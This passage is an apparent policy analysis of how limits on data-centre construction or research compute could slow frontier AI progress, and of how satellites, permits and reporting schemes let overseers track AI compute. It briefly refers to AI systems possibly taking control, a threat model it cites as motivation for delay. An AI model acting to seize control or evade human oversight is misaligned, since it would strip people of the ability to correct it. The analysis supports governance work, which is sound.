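Those inputs predate METR's evidence of faster progress. If coding will be fully automated before 2030, a halt in 2027 would resemble the late case more than the early one, and nine years is too high an estimate of the delay.

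According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a software-only singularity could take AI from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years. A halt that began after this process had started might gain very little time. Whether a shortage of compute would prevent such a singularity is unsettled.

### Longer lead times

Any estimate of the time a limit would buy depends on a forecast of what would happen without one. Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) that growth in compute would slow even without a limit. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but one that needs millions has to wait for new data centres and power plants, and eventually for new chip factories.

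| What limits expansion | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

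Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather fund a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. Slower building at each stage delays that decision.

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute lengthens lead times by about a year. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would be built around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

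The size of this delay is less certain than its direction. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would give a date of about 2032. Epoch AI reaches 2035 by letting the longer waits accumulate from stage to stage. When it discusses uncertainties, Epoch AI also uses eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says the true figure could be four months.

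Companies can also shorten lead times. xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Longer lead times would not slow training runs straight away, because developers can devote a larger share of their existing compute to them. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years.

### Has building slowed since?

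So far it has not. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, both well above the 2.2-fold rate that Epoch AI expected to fall. The seven-month doubling time for the largest single site is also shorter than the nine months that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for the leading AI supercomputers, though the two measures differ slightly. Epoch AI (2025) also found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less.

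The sites now under construction show the first sign of a slowdown. Colossus 2 became the largest site in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's list, no other site passes it until October 2027, when a Google DeepMind site called Goodnight reaches 2 million. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean the size of the largest site was doubling about every ten months. At the earlier pace of doubling every seven months, the largest site would have about 6.5 million by then.

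This only weakly supports the lead-time argument. Epoch AI estimates that its data cover 44% of the world's AI compute, so they may omit a larger site. Total compute can also grow when the largest site does not. For example, Meta's Prometheus, Stargate's Abilene and a site in Cedar Rapids should all reach about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Forecasts of a slowdown have been premature before. In the early 2020s CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that growth in compute could not last long and might already be slowing, because training was expensive and chips were in limited supply, but the growth continued for years.

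Financing may now limit building before lead times do. In August, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). AI stocks then fell sharply in October and November. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) attribute the fall to doubts about revenue and expect data centres to grow more slowly as a result. If they are right, a legal limit would gain less time than a comparison with the past trend implies, because some of the building it forbids would not have happened even without it.

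### Why a freeze on building acts late

A ban on new data centres leaves every existing chip running. If the ban applies only to new permits, sites already under construction can also open, and compute would keep growing into 2028. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, their current pace, they would grow a hundredfold in the two years before the ban had its full effect.

Stopping construction already under way would make the effect come sooner, but compute would still grow because operators could put newer chips in finished buildings. At the present rate of improvement, this would roughly double a site's compute in two years on the same power supply. Krueger (2026) wants to stop AI development altogether and argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that a law with that aim has to target chips.

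The frontier developers could also gain chips that others now use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceX's AI business) together used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how long operators take to install the chips they buy. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

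Suppose the world's total stopped growing and these three companies took over all the rest. A group with 30% of the total could grow 3.3-fold, and one with 20% could grow fivefold. At a threefold annual pace, the time this would take is

ln(3.3) / ln(3) ≈ 1.1 years and ln(5) / ln(3) ≈ 1.5 years

For up to a year and a half, then, a freeze might not slow the leaders at all.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the company figures in September. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier AI division and 0.62 million for SpaceX. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because both parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and other work.

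| Group | Share of working compute | Most it could grow by taking the rest | Time this would last at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, end of 2025 | 22–30% | 3.4–4.5 times | 1.1–1.4 years |
| The same three, end of 2026 (projected) | 30–39% | 2.5–3.4 times | 0.8–1.1 years |
| All five developers, end of 2025 | 38–51% | 2.0–2.6 times | 0.6–0.9 years |

The 2026 projection assumes that the three companies' compute quadruples and the world's triples, as Epoch AI expected in May. The five-company row is the better guide to how long the frontier as a whole could keep growing, because chips that Anthropic takes from Google DeepMind do not add to the total.

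All these figures are upper limits, because other users have contracts and many would pay more to keep their chips. Prices per chip-hour had already risen about 30% by May 2026, when Epoch AI suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were causing the shortage. But large transfers do happen. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

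A developer can also move its own chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so using all of it for research would double its research capacity. If compute grows threefold a year, that doubling equals another seven or eight months of growth. But the company would lose the revenue that pays for the chips, so a smaller shift is more plausible.

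### Limiting research instead of construction

Limits on how developers use their chips would avoid most of this lag. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company cap the share of its compute used to make AI more capable. The freed chips would be used to serve customers, research safety and protect against misuse. In their example, a company starts by using 64% of its compute for capabilities research. A 15% cap would cut that compute by about three-quarters without closing or cancelling any data centres.

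They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, though they call this figure rough. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, so they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

The cap and a construction freeze work best together. Because the cap limits research to 15% of a company's total compute, the company could still expand its research by renting more chips. If its total tripled each year, it would regain the research compute it lost to the cap in about 16 months. A construction freeze would eventually prevent this, once the company had no more chips to take from others. The cap would also need auditors to check what each chip is doing, whereas a freeze needs only an inspector at the site.

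The value of a delay depends on its timing as well as its length. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) treats restraint as one of three ways to make advanced AI safer, alongside better safety methods and better risk assessment. Extra months are more useful if researchers can spend them studying systems that already show the dangerous behaviour. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* objects to pauses on similar grounds, because they don't provide the most time at the levels of ability where it matters. The essay recommends layered limits on research compute and a deployment tax that depends on a system's capability.

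### Would a pause store up a jump?

Another objection is that a pause only postpones progress, which then arrives all at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in 2023, reasoning that if advanced AI came early, there would be less of a "compute overhang" and its later progress would be more gradual. A compute overhang is a stock of chips large enough to allow a sudden jump in AI ability once developers are free to use them or learn how.

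The argument is strong against a pause that covers only large training runs. Companies would still have a reason to buy chips, since the same hardware earns money by serving customers, and they could keep testing new methods in small experiments. Suppose such a pause lasted a year, in which training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold, and algorithms still improved 3.5-fold. The first large run after the pause could use 17.5 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, the time horizon would rise about 3.7-fold in one step, to where it would have been without the pause. The public would have gained a year before the jump but no lasting delay, and nobody would have seen the intermediate models.

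A freeze on building would have a different result, because the chips for that larger run would not be in place. If research compute stayed fixed for a year, algorithms might improve about 2.25-fold (again taking β as 1 for illustration), which would raise the time horizon about 1.4-fold. When the freeze ended, compute would start growing again from its old level, so most of the delay would last.

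Buyers could still stockpile some chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, at the end of 2025 they had already paid for 4–8 million H100-equivalents that they had not yet switched on. Chip makers could add to that stock quickly, since Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. But buyers seem unlikely to pay for years of output with nowhere to install it, especially as chips lose value when better ones appear. They would be more likely to cancel orders or build in other countries, if those countries allowed it.

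Cancelled orders could make the delay outlast the freeze. A new chip factory takes four or five years to build, so a freeze long enough to stop companies from starting one would restrict the supply of chips well after data-centre construction resumed. Recovery would be gradual because of the same lead times that make a freeze slow to take effect.

The size of the jump after a freeze would depend on what companies were allowed to finish during it. If they could complete buildings, power plants and chip deliveries but not switch on new sites, they could bring all of it into use within months of the freeze ending. A freeze that stopped construction would leave them with one or two years of building to do.

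## Can outsiders see what is being built?

To enforce a limit on construction, a government would have to find the sites, measure them and work out how close they are to opening. The most detailed public record of these sites comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that can't compel anyone to give it information. It uses news reports, satellite images and local permits, so a government could copy its method.

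### Finding a site

Epoch AI starts its search for a data centre with a lead from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another database. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from a New York Times article. They knew only that some of these were in Madison County, so they looked through satellite images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Sometimes they find other sites while searching for one, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park and came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

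From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Three kinds of equipment outside the building distinguish it:

- **Cooling equipment** stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones.
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, are narrow rectangles in regular rows beside the building. They have no visible fans.
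- **A substation** is typically a grey slab with transformers and cables on it. In China and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, it may be inside a building of its own.

Analysts look for these features in combination. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists.

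Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, show cleared land and new buildings. Identifying the equipment requires images at about 50 centimetres per pixel, and counting small fans requires 30 centimetres or better. Recent images that sharp cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centres from images alone. Even in Madison County, the researchers began with the name of the county and the company.

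When images are not enough, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents, and often finds the exact address in a permit. Developers usually need air, water and building permits, and many local governments publish the applications online. The air permit is often the most useful because it lists the number and capacity of the diesel backup generators. Developers often install enough generators to power the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a clue to the site's planned power. This clue is becoming less reliable because backup capacity at the largest sites is increasingly well below peak power.

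Gas turbines need an air permit too, and the applications can include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Satellite images show how much of the plan has been built.

### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the site's power:

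IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The multiplier given earlier, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others, is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE).

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted capacity is

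144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power, so at a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

A third formula converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

With the same factor of 1.74 for servers and networks as before, 175 MW would run about 100,000 chips drawing 1,000 watts each. The site's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each one.

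Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a building contains from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI would assume a mix of Google's TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips. This inference can affect the compute estimate more than the fan count does. By Epoch AI's latest figures, Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has about 790. An analyst who measured New Carlisle's power perfectly but assumed it had the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its compute by about half.

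Companies sometimes disclose the number and type of chips at a site. Epoch AI can then estimate the site's power from its chips, a method it trusts more than estimating from cooling.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI's estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained a site's true cooling capacity. In other cases, it could compare the cooling model's results only with a reference value, such as a power figure calculated from a known number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of the reference. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these same reference values, and the largest error was greater before the adjustment. The range therefore shows how well the model fits known sites, and its estimates for new sites may be less accurate.

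A separate Epoch AI analysis gives a more cautious figure, with 80% of its IT power estimates falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 1,000 MW, the true figure is probably between about 710 and 1,400 MW. The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, because the same equipment removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

Comparing several independent sources makes large errors less likely. For Stargate's Abilene site, Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports of capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI considers 147 MW the most trustworthy. Across eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW. That is precise enough to rank the site among the world's largest, but it would be a weak basis for fining a company that exceeded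 a limit by 10%.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the cooling model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, whose fans indicate a different amount of cooling. They caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error could go unnoticed.

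Opening dates are harder to estimate than size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Prometheus would pass 1 GW of total facility power in May 2026 and Abilene in July. By late November, Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power, less than 1 GW in total even at a peak PUE of 1.4. Abilene had only six buildings in September, or about 0.9 GW at 147 MW each. Even the number of buildings already working can be uncertain, and Epoch AI overcounted Abilene's in April.

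Thermal images could help show whether a finished data centre has started running, because a working one is warmer than an empty building. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using satellites such as HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, which can take thermal images at 3.5 metres per pixel. If these satellites work as hoped, an analyst could check without entering the building or flying a drone over it.

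### Checking what companies say

Even imprecise measurements can show that a statement is false. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, due to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A press release on 21 April 2025 said the site's steel structures were complete. However, a satellite image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork only neared completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists, which compared the images with the announcements, acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the same press release moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fitted the images much better.

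Outsiders have also found equipment that a company had no permit to install. In the spring of 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15. An official who relied only on the permits would have missed 20 of them. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

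Satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines, but someone would have had to buy the images and count the turbines. Clouds can hide a site for long periods, and little changes on the outside once construction ends. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers ordinary satellite images better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. It also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or their power use. Epoch AI has since shown that cooling equipment gives a useful estimate of power, but to estimate compute it still has to know or guess which chips are installed.

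### What Epoch AI's database misses

Coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 the database listed 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's count, it listed 75 sites in August 2026 and 99 by late November. Those 99 sites had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power.

Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It calculates this share by comparing the compute at its listed sites with an estimate of the world total based on chip sales. More than half of the total is therefore probably at sites the database does not list. Not all of these sites are secret, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones.

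Sites below 100 MW are the easiest to miss, and although each matters little, together they could hold a lot of compute. Some large buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

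In places that publish no permits, satellites can still measure a finished building but cannot show what its owner plans to add. Partly for this reason, the database covers the United States much better than China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation based on Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. The low count is therefore not evidence that China has few sites. The method can still work in China, where Epoch AI has measured a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

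The database also extends only two or three years ahead, because it includes only sites where construction has started. Epoch AI can't always identify who uses the chips, so it labels its entries for owners and users as confident, likely or speculative.

The database is more useful for overseeing frontier AI than one might expect from its 46% coverage, because the largest training runs need the largest sites, which attract the most news and are the hardest to hide. But the accuracy figures come from a period when companies had little reason to hide anything. If a legal limit depended on visible fans, a developer could put its cooling indoors or spread its chips over many smaller buildings. The heat would still have to escape, so a gigawatt site would remain difficult to hide.

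### US government surveys

The US government has no comparable list. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use. Yet *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) cites recent estimates that large data centres use at least 10% of the electricity sold in at least four states.

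In March, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies in these areas and asked each to report on at least one data centre. A company with ten sites could therefore describe just one, or decline to take part. The questions covered electricity use, energy sources, cooling, servers and the building itself. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked for a compulsory survey, and in an April letter to Warren, EIA (2026) described the pilots as a necessary step towards one.

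EIA proposed a national survey on 27 November. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power and have about 1,400 respondents. It would run annually from 2027 and collect data for the previous year. EIA expects responding to cost about $1.2 million a year in total, or roughly $830 per respondent, which is trivial for companies whose largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars.

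Three things limit the survey's use for oversight. EIA would publish only combined figures, and the law that protects statistical data also bars agencies from using individual answers for regulation. The notice doesn't list the questions or make clear whether companies will have to respond. The results will also be old by the time they appear. A site that opens in January 2027 would first enter the survey in 2028, when the largest site could have more than three times as much compute if the recent trend continues.

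Grid operators have more current information because large customers must ask them for a connection. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, proposed a register of large users in July (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers that use at least 50 MW, according to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, 2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). Such a register could miss sites that generate all their own power.

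Connection requests are also a poor measure of how much companies will build. The head of the power company Vistra told investors that speculation by developers had inflated the queues across the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Epoch AI's count has the opposite problem because it leaves out projects until construction starts. The Energy Department sees value in following projects between the connection request and the start of construction. It told FERC in October that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or fail would help assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

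### Europe collects the data but keeps it secret

The European Union already requires operators to report on each data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. That threshold is half the one in EIA's proposal. The reports go into a database run by the European Commission, which publishes data from it on energy performance and water use.

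The public can't see the figures for any single site. Companies regard these figures as commercially sensitive. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) revealed that the 2024 rules contain a confidentiality clause because Microsoft lobbied for it, as did DigitalEurope, an industry association to which Google, Amazon and Meta belong. Ten legal experts told the journalists that the clause could violate the EU's own transparency rules.

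The clause has had practical effects. According to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities to keep data on individual sites confidential and said the Commission had so far refused every request for access. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

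Secrecy from the public would matter less for oversight if officials had complete, usable data, but a duty to report does not guarantee this. Ireland missed the first two reporting rounds, according to The Journal. The scheme also measures environmental performance, so it can show that a building uses a lot of electricity but not how much AI compute it contains. The Dutch research group SOMO (2026) criticised the Commission for not monitoring actual data-centre capacity, and the reply it printed cited the existing reports on energy and water.

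### Agreements with local officials

Some companies ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project. An official who signs may know which company wants to build and how much power it wants, but be unable to tell residents or other public bodies. This can delay outside scrutiny until the company applies for permits, by which time the town may already have negotiated the main terms.

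The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in Congress in October, would require companies to disclose whether a site's owners had signed any of these agreements with public officials. They would also have to report who owns each site and how much energy and water it uses, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). The EIA would publish information on existing and proposed data centres, and companies that withheld or misreported it could be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

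| Source | Sites covered | Information | Public figures for single sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database | 99 large AI sites, mostly in the US | Estimated power, compute and cost; owners, users and construction dates | Yes |
| EIA's proposed survey | US data centres from 1 MW | Energy use; physical and operational features | No |
| EU database | EU data centres from 500 kW | Energy and water performance | No |
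| Data Center Oversight Act (bill) | Existing and proposed US data centres | Owners, energy, water, costs to utility customers, nondisclosure agreements | Yes, if it passes |

### Why a nonprofit may know more than a regulator

Officials often know more than Epoch AI about a particular site. In May 2025 the Memphis utility knew that Colossus was receiving 150 MW and that another 150 MW had been requested, while Epoch AI's estimates of the site's capacity ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. But the utility had no reason to compare Colossus with a site in Texas, and an air-quality office has no reason to estimate how many chips a site's generators could power. Epoch AI gathers these scattered records and estimates how much AI compute they imply.

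Epoch AI's researchers can publish a rough estimate and correct it later, while a statistics agency has to test its questions, invite public comment and get its forms approved. EIA will have taken about a year to go from its first pilots to a national survey, and Epoch AI expanded its coverage from 13 sites to 99 in about the same time.

Political priorities also matter. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) observes that the executive branch has put less effort into gathering data than into speeding up permits and expanding the energy supply. EIA's November proposal partly addresses that criticism, but only for energy.

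Epoch AI could not replace official reporting, because much of its evidence comes from regulatory documents. Air permits are one of its best sources on what companies plan to build. If a state stopped publishing permit applications, or let developers redact more of them, the whole country's data-centre programme would be harder to follow.

### What mandatory reporting would add

The number and type of chips at each site would be the most valuable information to add. Satellite images don't show it, and no official scheme described here is known to collect it. Having it would remove the largest guess in Epoch AI's estimates of compute. Companies could also report when each building starts running and how much power it uses. Epoch AI puts average use at 60–80% of capacity, so the 99 sites in its data probably draw between 12 and 16 GW.

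These reports would help limit the build-out only if they went to an agency that could act on them, and more often than once a year. Quarterly reports on sites above 50 or 100 MW would cover far fewer companies than EIA's survey. The agency could check the reports against satellite images. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 can reveal a building that the company left out or a site twice as large as reported, though it can't confirm that the reported power is correct to within 10%.

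The reports would also have to name both the owner and the user of the chips. Otherwise an official asking about the Shackelford County site would not learn of OpenAI's involvement.

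## Can overseers find out what the chips are used for?

Even a complete list of chips, owners and users would not show whether a site is training a new model or serving existing ones. An overseer has to get this information from the companies, their records or the hardware.

Governments and researchers have tried or proposed four ways to find out what the chips are used for: requirements to report large clusters, requirements for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, checks by cloud providers on their customers, and records or checks built into chips. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

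### Reporting large clusters

A cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on the same job. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s and had networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition singles out clusters suited to training, because chips training one model together have to keep exchanging data. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

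It takes 50,000 H100 chips to reach the threshold if their peak speed on 8-bit numbers counts. Stargate's Abilene site will exceed the threshold about 20-fold at full size. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order showed that this kind of reporting is administratively workable. But nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something.

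Cluster reports would show which chips a site contains, but not what they are used for. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, so reports on single clusters may not reveal how large a run is.

### Thresholds on training compute

A compute threshold applies to the model instead of the cluster. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, in addition to the duties for all general-purpose models. The revoked US order also required developers to report on models above a threshold ten times as high.

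Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The cluster performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

and reaches the EU threshold after

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

The table repeats the calculation for other clusters, again at 40% of peak speed. The figures for the two named sites apply if the whole site works on one run and uses 8-bit numbers.

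| Cluster | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10¹⁹ | 29 days | 9–10 months |
| 100,000 chips | 10²⁰ | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100-equivalents) | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 3.2 hours | 32 hours |
| Hyperion, planned for January 2028 (3.7 million) | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 56 minutes | 9 hours |

The cluster of 10,000 chips is a tenth of the size at which the US order applied, yet it could train a model that passes the EU threshold in a month. A rule on clusters and a rule on models therefore apply to different groups of developers.

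Compute at the largest single site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the time the largest site needs to reach any fixed compute threshold falls by about 70% a year. A duty that begins when a run crosses the threshold gives regulators almost no warning, so developers would have to give notice before they start. The threshold also stops separating frontier models from the rest, because more and more ordinary models exceed it, while the largest runs exceed it by a factor of hundreds.

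Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would offset only 17 months of growth. The AI Act allows the EU to update its threshold but has no formula for doing so automatically.

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold instead. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training will take less than 10²⁵ in about 22 months. A single threshold therefore can't both find the most advanced developers, for which it should rise over time, and catch a particular dangerous ability, for which it should fall. Ansari treats thresholds as a first screen to select which models need closer testing, which seems to be the most that training compute can justify.

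Even a well-chosen threshold depends on developers calculating their compute honestly. Ansari found that the EU, the US order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on compute figures that companies reported about themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed every relevant run. It is also unclear what compute to count when a developer reuses parts of an older model or trains a small model on a larger one's answers.

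Measurements from outside a data centre can only set an upper limit on how much computation it could have done. In 90 days, a million H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 600 times the EU threshold. An overseer who knew the exact size of Abilene could rule out a training run larger than this, but could not tell whether the site had trained one enormous model or hundreds of smaller ones.

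### Compute spent after training

Training thresholds apply to only a small part of what developers do with their chips. At OpenAI, R&D took half of all compute in 2025. If final training runs still used a tenth of R&D compute, as they did in 2024, they used about 5% of the total. The rest went to experiments, other development work and serving models.

Some of that compute makes models more capable, because a developer can let a finished model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can spend more compute on each answer. The lower figure is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Ansari found that none of the existing thresholds imposes any duty on compute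 spent this way.

With this kind of substitution, the developer pays for extra compute every time someone uses the model. This is expensive for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but more affordable when the developer is the only user and each answer is valuable, as when AI agents carry out research inside the company. A rule based on training compute is therefore weakest for internal AI research, the use that matters most to the pace of AI progress.

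Rules for compute used after training are at an earlier stage. Ansari rated 20 possible measures and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. Those ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates, and none of the measures would be adequate against a capable state running its own models. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, because a second rater who repeated seven of them gave the same rating in only five cases.

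### Checks by cloud providers

Companies that rent out chips already record the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn, for billing and maintenance. A government could require them to keep these records, verify each customer's identity and report large users. These customer checks are modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks use against money laundering. The 2023 order required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when foreigners used their services to train large models.

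A provider can do much of this without seeing a customer's data or code. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a compute threshold. With chips like those in the example above, one chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the EU threshold corresponds to about 7 million chip-hours. A warning at half the threshold would come after about 3.5 million.

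Chip-hours don't distinguish training from serving, but patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity can help. Ansari reports that software trained on such patterns identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, or about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs. The test used data from a cooperative computing centre, and researchers have not systematically tested how well the software works when customers disguise their jobs.

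The difference between training a model and serving it to users is also shrinking. In reinforcement learning, much of the work consists of the model attempting tasks, which uses the chips much as answering users does. A classifier might label a large reinforcement-learning run as a mixture of training and serving.

Customer checks only work where different companies own and use the chips. For example, a regulator could check OpenAI's reports against Oracle's records at most Stargate sites. Google DeepMind mostly uses its parent company's chips, so a rule for cloud customers would add little there unless it also covered a company's use of its own hardware.

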